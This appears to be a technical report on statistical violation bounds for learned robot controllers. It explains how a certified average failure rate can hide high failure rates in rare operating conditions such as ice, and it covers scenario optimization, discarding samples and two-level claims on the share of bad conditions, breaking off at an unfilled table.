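# Averaged violation bounds that hide high failure rates in particular operating conditions

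## What a violation bound says and what it averages over

A violation bound is an upper limit on the probability that a system breaks its safety requirement. Engineers use such bounds for systems that are too complicated to analyse completely. Today these are mainly learned controllers, which are programs that steer a robot, vehicle or aircraft and get their behaviour from training instead of from rules written by a designer. To calculate a bound, an engineer runs the controller in many randomly chosen situations, counts the failures, and uses the count to work out how often the controller can fail in new situations from the same source. The bound and its confidence level together are called a certificate. A typical certificate puts the failure rate at no more than 1% with 95% confidence.

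That 1% is an average over every situation the sampling could have produced, most of them common and easy, a few rare and hard. Someone who relies on the system usually wants to know how often it fails in the conditions they face, which they can't determine from the average.

### A delivery robot in four conditions

Suppose a four-legged robot delivers parcels to people's doors. Each delivery is an episode. A violation, or failure, is an episode in which the robot breaks its safety requirement, here by falling over or dropping the parcel. An operating condition is any describable state of the surroundings or the task, and this robot meets four: dry ground, rain, a heavy load and ice. To keep the arithmetic simple, every delivery belongs to exactly one condition, so "heavy load" means a heavy load on dry ground.

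The mixture is the probability distribution over operating conditions from which the test deliveries come. Condition k has a share w_k, which is its probability under the mixture, and a failure rate v_k, which is the chance of a violation given that condition k holds. The averaged violation probability V is the chance of a violation in a delivery from the whole mixture. It is the sum of the failure rates, each weighted by its share:

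V = Σ w_k v_k

With some invented figures:

| Condition | Share w_k | Failure rate v_k | Contribution w_k v_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ground | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Rain | 14% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Heavy load | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Ice | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Whole mixture | 100% | | V = 0.40% |

Half of V comes from ice, although only one delivery in a hundred takes place on it. A second robot that fails in 0.4% of deliveries in every one of the four conditions has exactly the same V. An engineer who records only passes and failures over the whole mixture can't tell the two robots apart, and would have to split the samples by condition to do so. (An average over day and night driving can hide poor braking for pedestrians after dark in the same way.)

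In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, to carry loose stacked boxes on a rimless board over slopes and steps. They report a mean success rate of 0.850 across eight real-world tasks, compared with 0.675 for a baseline controller. If each failure counts as a violation, the observed average violation rate is 15% with the eight tasks weighted equally. Weighting the tasks differently could change that average.

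### Testing a finished controller

The simplest way to bound V applies to a controller that nobody changes once testing begins. Draw N deliveries independently from the mixture and run them. If the true violation probability is V, the chance that all N succeed is (1 − V)^N. Now suppose that V is larger than some limit ε. Then a clean record has a probability below (1 − ε)^N, and if N is large enough this is a small number. So the tester picks a tolerable probability of error β in advance, chooses N so that

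(1 − ε)^N ≤ β,

and on seeing no failures declares that V ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β.

For ε = 1% and β = 5%, the smallest sufficient N is 299, since 0.99^298 is just over 0.05 and 0.99^299 is just under it. Quality inspectors know the same number. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a guide to pass-fail testing, equates 299 tests without a failure with 95% confidence of 99% reliability.

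Even a good system can easily fail this test. The robot in the table has V = 0.4%, well below the limit, but it has only about a 30% chance of completing 299 deliveries without a failure. A tester can improve those odds by running a longer test and allowing some failures. The general rule replaces (1 − ε)^N with the probability of seeing k or fewer failures in N trials when the failure rate is exactly ε. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) gives this rule as the tightest available for a held-out test set. Allowing one failure raises N from 299 to 473 for the same ε and β, and gives the robot in the table a 44% chance of passing. The tester has to choose the plan beforehand, because running 299 trials, seeing one failure and then deciding to continue to 473 makes the real probability of error larger than β.

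### Designing a controller from the samples

When samples are expensive, engineers often want to use all of them for the design instead of holding some back for a test. Suppose a team draws N deliveries from the mixture and then picks the fastest gait that passes all of them. The zero-failure formula no longer applies, because the team chose the gait for its clean record on those deliveries, which makes that record much weaker evidence.

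The scenario approach is a method for exactly this situation: it designs a decision from N sampled situations, the scenarios, and bounds the decision's violation probability on new ones. It goes back to Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, who showed that a solution which satisfies enough randomly chosen constraints violates only a small portion of all the others. The sharp version dates from 2008, when Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that V ≤ ε holds with confidence at least 1 − β whenever

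Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β.

Here N is the number of sampled situations and d is the number of decision variables, the quantities the designer can set (for the gait, perhaps step height, body height and speed). C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i situations out of N. Each term is the probability that a system with failure rate ε fails exactly i times in N trials, so the sum is the probability that it fails fewer than d times.

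Setting d = 1 leaves only the term (1 − ε)^N, which is the formula for the zero-failure test. Setting d = 2 gives the formula for a test that allows one failure. Each further variable that the designer tunes therefore raises the required sample size by as much as allowing one more failure in a test of a finished controller.

The reason lies in what Campi and Garatti call support constraints. A sampled situation is a support constraint if removing it would change the solution, and a convex problem with d variables has at most d of them. Removing all the other samples would not change the design, so they serve roughly as test data that the design has passed. The comparison is only rough because nobody knows which samples are the supporting ones until the design is finished, which the sum in the formula accounts for. When a problem always has exactly d support constraints, the formula gives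 the exact probability that V exceeds ε, so no tighter bound can hold for all convex problems.

The paper's example uses 1,650 points drawn at random in the plane, from any probability density, and the strip of least vertical width that contains them all. Three numbers define the strip (its slope, height and half-width), so the formula with d = 3 shows, with confidence of about 1 − 10^−5, that the strip contains at least 99% of the probability mass. With ten variables and the same ε and β, the required N is 2,942, whereas an earlier bound required 8,675.

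*A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues, 2024) lists the assumptions behind the violation bound. The samples must be independent and come from one distribution, the sampled problem must have a unique solution and a feasible set with a non-empty interior, and the constraints must be convex in the decision variables. Convexity means that if two settings both pass in a given situation, every blend of the two also passes. Constraints on the weights of a neural network are generally not convex, which looks like a serious obstacle for learned controllers.

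In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) use a neural network as a safety certificate, a function over the system's states. If certain inequalities hold everywhere, the function proves a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal while avoiding danger. They train the network by ordinary means, freeze everything except its last layer, and choose that layer's weights by solving a linear program over up to a million sampled states. For a simulated pendulum, they show with confidence 1 − 10^−9 that the inequalities hold everywhere except on a set of states with probability at most 5.6 × 10^−5 under the sampling distribution, and they offer no guarantee inside that set.

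Paccagnan and colleagues drop the convexity requirement. Their procedure starts with an empty training set, adds the sample on which the current controller does worst, retrains, and repeats until every unused sample passes. The bound on V depends on the number of samples used in training, which plays the role of d in the convex formula. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) apply a related idea to whole trajectories. They draw starting states from a stated distribution, learn a neural certificate from the resulting runs, and bound the chance that it is invalid for a new run. In *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*, Calafiore (2026) works out the exact distribution of V when the number of decisive samples is random, and shows that plugging the observed number into the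 familiar formula can give a wrong result.

### How often the system fails and how often the certificate is wrong

Both kinds of certificate contain two small probabilities, which people new to the subject regularly mix up. ε limits how often the robot's deliveries fail, while β limits how often the random draw of samples is so lucky that the stated bound is false. If a thousand teams each had a robot whose V was slightly above 1%, and each ran 299 deliveries, about fifty would see no failure and wrongly certify that V ≤ 1%. β = 5% refers to this rate of wrong certification. It doesn't mean that 5% of deliveries fail or that a particular robot has a 5% chance of being bad.

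Even specialists make mistakes with these figures. In *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army Research Laboratory report written to help statisticians answer such questions on the spot, Collins (2010) tells a client who wants 95% reliability with 90% confidence to make 29 runs without a failure. But 0.95^29 is about 0.23, so 29 failure-free runs give only 77% confidence in 95% reliability. The client needs 45 runs. Twenty-nine would be enough for 90% reliability with 95% confidence.

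The two also differ greatly in price. In the zero-failure test, cutting β from 5% to 0.001% raises N from 299 to 1,146, less than a factor of four for a certificate that is wrong five thousand times less often. Cutting ε by a mere factor of ten, to 0.1%, raises N to 2,995. For designs with d variables, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, give a simpler but looser formula that makes the pattern visible:

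N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

N grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/β. With ten variables and ε = 1%, reducing β from 10^−5 to 10^−10 raises N from 4,303 to 6,606.

Published certificates therefore often come with very high confidence, such as 1 − 10^−9, which a reader can easily mistake for a measure of safety. A robot with ε = 1% and β = 10^−10 may still fail in one delivery out of a hundred. The tiny β only makes it nearly certain that the long-run failure rate is no higher than 1%. Samari and colleagues add that such a guarantee can't exclude rare but critical violations, since reducing ε to zero would take infinitely many samples.

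### Where the mixture comes from

For a robot that learns in simulation, the mixture is largely set in a configuration file. Domain randomization varies simulator settings at random during training so that the controller doesn't depend on one idealised version of the physics. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a study of four-legged walking, varies payload and friction in the environment, and motor delay and sensor noise in the robot. Namura and colleagues randomize many quantities, including the friction of the feet, from 0.3 to 1.2, and the mass of the lower box, from 0.2 to 4 kg. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), another project on four-legged robots, uses a friction range of 0.4 to 1.1.

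These ranges determine what share of the draws each kind of surface gets. If the simulator draws friction uniformly, surfaces with a coefficient below 0.4 make up about 11% of draws from the wider range and none from the narrower one. Neither range includes surfaces below 0.3, where ice generally falls, so a certificate based on these draws is valid but contains no information about ice.

Samples from a training run don't necessarily meet the theorems' assumptions. Namura and colleagues train their base controller with a curriculum. Terrain gets harder when the robot scores at least 0.8 on a measure of competence and easier when it scores 0.5 or less. Later situations depend on earlier performance, so they aren't independent draws from one mixture. To certify a controller trained this way, a team has to fix a mixture and draw fresh situations from it.

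The mixture also doesn't have to match how often situations occur. Campi and Garatti note that the sampling probability is sometimes the actual frequency of situations and sometimes only the relative importance that someone attaches to them. The theorems are distribution-free, so they hold for any mixture, and the user needn't know its formula. But the guarantee covers only new situations drawn from the same mixture as the samples. If winter raises the delivery robot's share of ice from 1% to 10% at the expense of dry ground, every v_k stays the same, but V rises from 0.4% to about 2.2%. A certificate of V ≤ 1% from the autumn then no longer applies to the robot's deliveries.

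## How much failure an averaged bound permits in one condition

### The largest failure rate that fits under the bound

Suppose a certificate establishes that V ≤ ε. V is the sum of the terms w_k v_k, and none of them can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total:

w_k v_k ≤ V ≤ ε

Dividing by w_k, and remembering that a failure rate can't exceed 100%, gives

v_k ≤ min(1, ε/w_k).

Nobody can conclude more than this about condition k from ε and w_k alone. Imagine a system that fails at exactly this rate in condition k and never fails anywhere else. Its V equals ε or w_k, whichever is smaller, so the certificate is true of that system and can't imply a lower limit on v_k. For ε = 1% the limits are:

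| Share w_k | Largest possible v_k |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 100% |

For a condition that makes up half of the mixture, the guarantee is still useful, since the failure rate can be at most twice the headline figure. For a condition with a share of 1% or less, the certificate is compatible with any failure rate, even 100%. These limits all follow arithmetically from V ≤ ε, so they hold simultaneously with the same confidence 1 − β for any number of conditions.

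Knowing how much the other conditions contribute to V can lower the limit on failures in one condition a little. In the earlier example of the delivery robot, dry ground, rain and heavy loads together contribute 0.20%. An engineer who knew that could subtract it from the 1%, which leaves 0.80% for ice and limits the failure rate on ice to 80%. This correction only helps if the robot fails in the other conditions, because otherwise the whole 1% could come from ice.

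Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, work with a more general inequality. If no event is more than M times as probable in use as in the distribution behind the samples, then a limit of ε/M on the sampled distribution guarantees a limit of ε in use. Restricting attention to condition k makes an event at most 1/w_k times as probable as before, so M = 1/w_k and the bound above drops out. (A matching lemma holds for the error rate of prediction sets.)

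In a city where 0.5% of deliveries are icy, a robot that falls on every icy delivery and never falls otherwise has a V of 0.5%, so the certificate "V ≤ 1%" is true. The robot passes the 299-delivery test only if the sample contains no icy deliveries, which has probability 0.995^299, or about 22%. Under the longer plan of 473 deliveries with one failure allowed, it passes about 32% of the time. If only 0.1% of deliveries were icy, it would pass the 299-delivery test about 74% of the time. The rarer the condition, the more likely it is that a robot that always fails in it will be certified.

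Certificates of this kind limit how much failure can occur, but not where it occurs. In *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) sample a robot's starting states and controller parameters uniformly and score each run for safety. They then use the same (1 − ε)^N calculation to bound the weighted volume of starting points that can lead to an unsafe run. That volume could be scattered across the whole space or concentrated in one part of it.

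### The worst region of a given share

The conditions so far had names. Suppose instead that a region may be any set of situations whatever, as long as its share is m. Let F be the set of situations in which the system fails, so that F has share V. The failure rate in a region A is the share of the overlap between A and F, divided by m. The overlap can't be larger than F or larger than A, so the rate is at most

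min(V, m)/m = min(1, V/m).

Some region of size m reaches this limit, assuming that no single situation has a noticeable share of its own, so that a region can be trimmed to exactly that size. If m is no larger than V, A can lie entirely inside F, and every situation in A is a failure. If m is larger than V, A can contain all of F plus enough successes to reach size m, and the failure rate is V/m.

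This is a somewhat weak warning about practice, because the region is defined by failures that have already happened. Nobody can know in the morning that today's deliveries will be exactly the ones the robot drops. A user needs to know how closely the failures coincide with a condition people can recognise beforehand.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) makes that dependence precise. The analyst chooses a list of attributes, such as weather and load, and considers every subpopulation that makes up at least a minimum share of cases and differs from the rest only through those attributes. The worst one consists of the cases with the highest expected loss given their attributes, with just enough cases to fill the minimum share. Its average loss is known in finance as the conditional value-at-risk.

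For the four-condition robot with V = 0.4%, the worst 5% of the mixture by this measure is all of the ice deliveries plus some of the heavy-load ones. Its failure rate is (0.20% + 0.04%)/5%, or 4.8%. If a region may be any set of deliveries, the worst 5% includes every failure, and its failure rate is 0.4%/5%, or 8%. Adding attributes, such as the slope of the street or the age of the battery, can raise the 4.8% towards 8% but never lower it. The rate reaches 8% once the attributes determine whether each delivery fails.

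### Why failures gather

Failures could be concentrated in one condition under an averaged bound, and there are two reasons to expect that they will be. First, ice reduces grip at every step of every icy delivery, so those deliveries tend to fail together. Second, a designer who maximises average performance under a limit on V has a reason to put the permitted failures wherever preventing them would reduce performance most. If a system did spread its failures evenly, v_k would be close to V in every condition and the average would be a fair guide.

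An example with invented numbers illustrates the second reason. Suppose 98% of deliveries are on dry ground and 2% are on ice, and the designer minimises the average delivery time subject to V ≤ 1%. On ice, a cautious gait never causes a fall, while the normal gait is 16 minutes faster but causes a fall in half of the deliveries. On dry ground, the normal gait never causes a fall, and a brisk gait is one minute faster than the normal one but causes a fall in 10% of deliveries. The designer may use either gait for any fraction of the deliveries in each condition.

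Each permitted fall saves 16/0.5 = 32 minutes on ice and 1/0.1 = 10 minutes on dry ground. Falls in both conditions count equally towards V, so the designer uses the allowance on ice first.

| Design | v on dry ground | v on ice | V | Average minutes saved per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No falls permitted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Same rate in both | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.10 |
| All falls on dry ground | 1.02% | 0% | 1% | 0.10 |
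| All falls on ice | 0% | 50% | 1% | 0.32 |

The best design under the averaged limit has a failure rate of 50% on ice, which is exactly the maximum ε/w_k. Nobody intended this, and the designer may never have looked at ice separately. The share of ice determines only how high v_k can go before the allowance is used up, not which condition the falls occur in.

The corner solution arises partly because the gaits are all-or-nothing. If each further minute saved causes more falls than the last, the designer will permit some falls in both conditions, up to the point where one more fall would save the same time in either. The failure rate will still be higher on ice if, at any given failure rate, one more fall saves more time there than on dry ground. If a rare condition takes little time to make safe, the same calculation leaves it safe. Failures should therefore concentrate where caution takes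 a lot of time, and the rate can rise further if the condition is rare, because a rare condition adds little to the average.

In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) find the same pattern for an investor who maximises expected utility under a cap on the probability of ending below a set level of wealth. The optimal portfolio protects the investor in moderately bad market states but leaves the worst states, whose total probability equals the cap, completely uninsured because they are the most expensive to insure. The investor's tastes and starting wealth don't affect which states go uninsured. Large losses are also larger than they would be without the cap, because it limits how often losses occur but not their size.

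*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a planning problem with the same structure, except that it limits expected cost instead of the probability of failure. A rover must cross a cave through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but is rocky with probability one half, and rocks cause damage costing 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The expected cost may not exceed 5. Before choosing, the rover gets a sensor reading of tunnel A that is right 80% of the time, so a "rocky" reading raises the expected cost of tunnel A to 8 and the opposite reading lowers it to 2. The two readings are equally likely, so the average is 5. The optimal plan therefore takes tunnel A even after a "rocky" reading, although tunnel B is safe. The paper calls this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction" and removes it by applying the limit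 again after every observation.

### Discarding the costliest samples

One version of the scenario approach lets the designer make this trade openly. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, draw N situations, discard r of them, and optimise the design against the rest. For a convex problem with d decision variables, V ≤ ε holds with confidence at least 1 − β whenever

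C(r + d − 1, r) Σ (from i = 0 to r + d − 1) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β.

With r = 0, this is the formula for a design that satisfies every sample. The theorem covers any rule for choosing which samples to drop, provided the final design violates every dropped sample. People drop samples to improve performance, so the natural rule is to drop the ones that limit it most.

Their main example uses five decision variables to fit a strip around a cubic curve so that it contains 2,000 random points. The strip that contains every point is 6.08 wide. Dropping ten points with a greedy rule narrows it to 4.32, and dropping ninety narrows it to 2.06, while the certified ε rises from 1.7% to 3.1% and then to 9.7%. The first ten discards reduce the width by 1.76 and the last ten by only 0.08, so a few points account for much of the width.

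An even simpler example in their appendix shows where the violations occur. A number δ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the designer wants the smallest x that is at least as large as δ with probability 80%. The answer is x = 0.8. If δ is a parcel's weight as a fraction of the maximum, this solution corresponds to a robot that carries every parcel up to 80% of the maximum weight and fails with every heavier one. The failure rate is 100% for the heaviest fifth of parcels and zero for the rest, so V is 20%.

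The theorem also applies to the delivery robot if its gait is treated as a convex problem with five variables. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 sampled deliveries are icy, these are the ones that force the robot to walk slowly, and the team has allowed itself to discard 40 samples. It will discard the icy ones. The strip example has the same N and d, so its figures apply here too, and the team can certify V ≤ 5.9% with confidence 1 − 10^−10. This certificate is correct even though no icy delivery influenced the final gait.

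Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, explains why future failures resemble the discarded samples. He treats the discards as "admissible exceptions" and assumes that the design stays the same if we remove a sample that the procedure neither discarded nor needed to determine the design. A new situation can then break the design only if the procedure would have discarded or needed it had it been among the samples. In convex problems, V averaged over the draw of the samples is at most (r + d)/(N + 1), or about 2.2% for 40 discards out of 2,000. Not every greedy rule meets this assumption, but if a rule does and it discards icy deliveries, the new deliveries that fail will be mostly icy too.

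A design that has to satisfy every sample is usually much safer than its certificate requires. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) treats this as a drawback, since the true optimum would have V close to ε whenever that improves performance. In Campi and Garatti's parcel example, where the limit is 20%, V is most likely to be near zero with 15 samples and no discards. With 552 samples and 93 discards, V clusters near 20%, although the chance of exceeding 20% is the same. Later work, such as *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020), tightens the bound for a particular removal scheme, again with the stated aim of improving performance at the same level of violation. These changes help the designer, but they remove an accidental safety margin for anyone who has to rely on the system in the sacrificed condition.

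### The SPiDR counterexample

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that train in simulators with randomised physics and must then respect a safety limit in the real world. Its appendix gives a counterexample showing that meeting the limit on average over the simulators does not guarantee meeting it in the real world. The counterexample does not prove that failures gather in one condition, though it is easy to misread that way.

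A system takes one of two actions and then stays permanently in one of two states. One state brings a reward and a safety cost at every step, and the other brings neither. In the simulators, the first action leads to the costly state with probability 1/2 + η and the second with probability 1/2. In reality, both probabilities are higher by η. The safety budget equals the first action's expected safety cost in simulation. With η = 5%, the first action leads to the costly state 55% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality, while the second does so 50% and 55% of the time. The limit is equivalent to 55%. Only the costly state brings a reward, so the optimiser picks the first action, which uses the whole budget in simulation and exceeds it in reality. The second action would have stayed within the limit. The same failure occurs for every positive η up to 1/4, so even a nearly perfect simulator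 doesn't prevent it.

The example shows that optimisation under an averaged limit can leave no margin, so that a small error in the wrong direction breaks the limit. It doesn't show how cost can concentrate in particular environments, because all its simulated environments are identical and the cost in each equals the average. After the proof, As and colleagues remark that unsafe transfer comes both from averaging the constraint and from the mismatch between simulation and reality, but in this example only the mismatch causes it.

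In their experiments on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, controllers trained with ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but broke it on the hardware. Controllers trained with an extra penalty wherever the simulators' predictions of the next state differed met the limit on both machines. These results, too, compare total costs for each task, so they don't show whether the violations clustered in particular conditions.

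### Problems that look similar

A lucky sample can produce a false certificate, and β limits that risk. The robot that always falls on ice is a different case, because its V really is 0.5%. Raising the confidence would leave its failure rate on ice at 100%.

A test mixture that doesn't match real use is a more closely related problem, and the inequality from Heinlein and colleagues covers both. In the earlier winter example, no event becomes more than ten times as probable, so V can grow at most tenfold. A customer who only orders on icy days is the extreme case, with M = 1/w_k. A mismatch makes the average wrong for the fleet, and the team can correct it by sampling from the right mixture. That correction doesn't stop failures from being concentrated in one condition. Even if ice makes up exactly 0.5% of both the tests and the real deliveries, the robot still falls every time it meets ice.

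Simpson's paradox also involves averages that hide conditions, but it requires a comparison between two systems. Suppose robot A fails in 0.1% of deliveries on dry ground and 10% on ice, and robot B fails twice as often in each condition. If half of A's tests are on ice but only 1% of B's are, A's average failure rate is 5.05% and B's is about 0.4%, so A looks nearly thirteen times worse even though it is the better robot. Testing both on the same mixture restores the correct order. With 1% of tests on ice, A's V is about 0.2%, but it still fails in 10% of icy deliveries.

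### Choosing a smaller ε

Tightening the averaged limit can cap the failure rate in individual conditions, because the bound v_k ≤ ε/w_k shrinks along with ε. Setting ε = L × m guarantees a failure rate of at most L in every condition with a share of at least m. For a 1% limit in conditions as rare as 0.5%, this gives ε = 0.005%. The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

This works, and unlike methods that depend on a list of conditions, its guarantee covers every region of share m or more, including regions nobody has thought of. The team also never has to decide whether a given street counts as icy.

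However small an ε the team picks, a condition with a share of ε or less may still have a failure rate of 100%. The team also needs to know that the share of ice is at least m. If the simulator never produces ice, M is infinite and no positive ε helps. Knowing only that the mixture in use is close to the tested one in some general sense doesn't help much either. Heinlein and colleagues looked for the stricter limit that would guarantee a violation rate of at most 1% across a family of 25 normal distributions. When they measured closeness by the largest ratio of probabilities, the limit was 0.49%. With three other common measures, including total variation, it was zero, so their method would have required a design with no violations.

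The stricter average also reduces performance in conditions that didn't need a stricter limit. In the two-gait example, lowering v on ice to 1% through the average requires ε = 0.02%. The designer still uses all the permitted falls on ice, leaving none for dry ground, and the saving drops from 0.32 minutes per delivery to 0.0064. Separate limits of 1% on dry ground and 1% on ice give the customer on ice the same protection and save 0.10 minutes per delivery, about sixteen times as much.

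Training against the worst region doesn't solve this problem if any set of cases can count as a region. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) proves that, when each case counts as either right or wrong, the risk under the worst reweighting of the data depends on the model only through its ordinary average risk, and rises with that average until the worst-case risk reaches 1. The formula min(1, V/m) has the same property: two robots with the same V have the same failure rate in their worst region of share m, whether their failures are scattered or all on ice. To favour the robot with scattered failures, an engineer has to restrict which regions count, for instance by setting a limit on v_k for ice.

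## Bounding the share of conditions in which a system fails often

An averaged bound barely limits the failure rate in a rare condition, while a separate limit for every condition requires a list of conditions and enough tests in each. An intermediate claim is that, in at least 98% of conditions, a delivery robot fails in at most 1% of deliveries. This suits a buyer who will use the robot in one place for a long time and can tolerate an occasional dropped parcel but not daily ones. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an industrial robot in a new warehouse, where occasional failures matter less than long-run throughput.

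### The two-level claim

Pick a tolerable failure rate p, and call a condition bad if its failure rate is above p. The bad share S(p) is the total share of the bad conditions:

S(p) = Σ w_k, summed over every k with v_k > p

In the claim S(p) ≤ s, p is the limit on the failure rate within a condition, and s is the stated limit on the share of conditions that exceed p. "98% of conditions" means conditions that together make up 98% of the mixture, regardless of how many there are. A condition can also be as specific as one day's weather, in which case there are infinitely many conditions and S(p) is the probability of drawing one whose failure rate exceeds p.

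A certificate for this claim needs a third small number, β, which is the chance that the certificate is wrong. Samari and colleagues describe the ordinary scenario guarantee as two nested layers of probability, with β as the outer layer and ε as the inner one. The two-level claim splits the inner layer into s and p.

The delivery robot that fails 20% of the time on ice and the robot that fails in 0.4% of deliveries everywhere both have V = 0.4%, but their bad shares differ:

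| Tolerated failure rate p | Bad share, failures mostly on ice | Bad share, failures spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 6% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 10% | 1% | 0% |

The even robot does better at every p from 0.4% to 20%, and worse between 0.1% and 0.4%. Which robot looks safer depends on p, so a buyer should choose p according to how much failure they can tolerate.

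If we plot S(p) against p from 0 to 100%, the area under the curve is exactly V. For the robot with the ice problem, the area is 100% × 0.1% + 20% × 0.4% + 6% × 0.5% + 1% × 19% = 0.40%. An averaged bound limits this area, while a two-level claim limits the height of the curve at one value of p.

### From the average to the bad share and back

The curve never rises as p increases, so a rectangle of width p and height S(p) fits underneath it. Its area is at most V. If V ≤ ε, then

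S(p) ≤ ε/p.

By Markov's inequality, conditions with a failure rate above p have a total share of at most ε/p. The earlier bound, v_k ≤ ε/w_k, limited the failure rate for a given share, while this one limits the share for a given failure rate. With ε = 1%, conditions with a failure rate above 20% have a total share of at most 5%. If p is 1% or less, the bound is at least 100% and gives no information. Neither bound can be improved if only ε is known.

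*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) applies the same step to a learned safety certificate. It first bounds a failure probability averaged over a system's states, then uses Markov's inequality to separate the states from the random disturbances.

For the opposite direction, suppose that S(p) ≤ s. The worst possible robot always fails in a share s of conditions and fails at rate p in all the others, so

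V ≤ s + (1 − s)p.

With s = 2% and p = 1%, V can be as high as 2.98%. Converting a bound on V into a bound on the share of conditions with high failure rates, and then back, gives a much weaker bound on V. For example, V ≤ 1% implies that at most 10% of conditions have a failure rate above 10%, but that statement by itself implies only that V ≤ 19%.

Running just two deliveries in each sampled condition helps to distinguish evenly spread failures from concentrated ones. The chance that both deliveries fail is the average of v_k² over the mixture. It is 0.041% for the robot with the ice problem and 0.0016% for the even robot, about 26 times less, although single deliveries can't distinguish the two. Markov's inequality also applies to v_k², so S(p) is at most this chance divided by p². For the even robot and p = 10%, that gives 0.16% instead of the 4% that follows from V.

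*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses pairs of measurements in this way for prediction intervals, which fail when the true value falls outside them. In one simulation with very uneven noise, intervals designed to miss 20% of the time did so on average, but the mean squared miss rate was 0.11. It would have been 0.04 if the miss rate had been the same in every case. The method had to widen the intervals until they missed only 10% of the time to bring the mean square down to about 0.04. When the intervals could adapt to the noise, the mean square was about 0.04 from the start, and the stronger guarantee required almost no widening.

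### Sampling tasks and running each many times

With many runs per condition, a tester can bound S(p) without going through V. The 2026 method by Schnitzer and colleagues does this for a finished controller, regardless of how its designers trained it. They call each condition a task, meaning an entire environment with its own physics, goal and starting positions. In this report's notation, the method has four steps:

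1. Draw N tasks independently from the mixture.
2. Run the controller many times on each task.
3. For each task, calculate a lower limit on the success rate that has at most a small probability γ of being wrong.
4. Flag the tasks whose lower limit is below 1 − p, and use their number b to bound the share of unseen tasks that are bad.

A handful of runs is too few for step 3. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot controllers, uses ten runs per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about single tasks. Even with 1,000 runs, the limit can be well above the observed failure rate. Four failures give an observed rate of 0.4%, but with γ = 0.01% the exact binomial upper limit is about 1.8%.

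Step 4 has to allow for an unrepresentative sample of tasks and also for false limits from step 3. With 250 tasks and γ = 0.01%, there is a 2.5% chance that at least one limit is false, which is already too much for a certificate with 99% confidence. The method therefore requires only K of the N − b unflagged limits to be true, and treats the other N − K tasks as if they were bad. The bound s is the solution of

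P(at least K of the N − b limits are true) − (1 − β/(N + 1)) = P(at most N − K bad tasks in N draws).

The right-hand side is calculated for a bad share of exactly s. The left-hand side is the error allowance that remains after accounting for false limits. Dividing β by N + 1 lets the tester try every K and keep the one that gives the smallest s.

In the paper's small example, an agent has to take five steps without slipping, and the probability of a slip varies between tasks. A 2% chance of slipping at each step gives a success rate of 0.98^5, or about 90%. Schnitzer and colleagues sampled 250 tasks, ran each 1,000 times and set the confidence at 99%. They knew the distribution of slip probabilities, so they could calculate the true share of tasks that meet any required success rate. The certified share stayed slightly below the true share.

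The larger experiments use the same confidence and γ = 0.01%. One has an agent cross a slippery bridge, with 200 tasks and 1,000 runs on each. In two others, the tasks vary the mass and size of a simulated running or walking body, and in a fourth a robot must visit some coloured zones and avoid others. For these three, the sample sizes were 50 tasks with 100 runs each, 100 with 300, and 200 with 1,000. Schnitzer and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and compared the certificates with estimates from 10 million runs per environment. The certified shares were below the estimates in every case, and closest where the share of successful tasks was high. (For the running and walking bodies the certificates concern average reward, not the probability of a violation.)

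### A simpler count

If the tester fixes p in advance, as the theorem also requires, there is a more direct way to do step 4. A bad task escapes flagging only if its limit is false, which has probability at most γ. A randomly drawn task is therefore flagged with probability at least (1 − γ)S(p), and the number of flagged tasks limits S(p) just as the number of failures limits V in an ordinary test. If no task is flagged, the bound is the s that solves

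(1 − (1 − γ)s)^N = β.

The following figures are for β = 1%, γ = 0.01% and pass-fail tasks on which the controller never fails in any run, so they are the best results these sample sizes allow:

| Tasks | Runs on each | Smallest p that can be certified | s from the theorem | s from the direct count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
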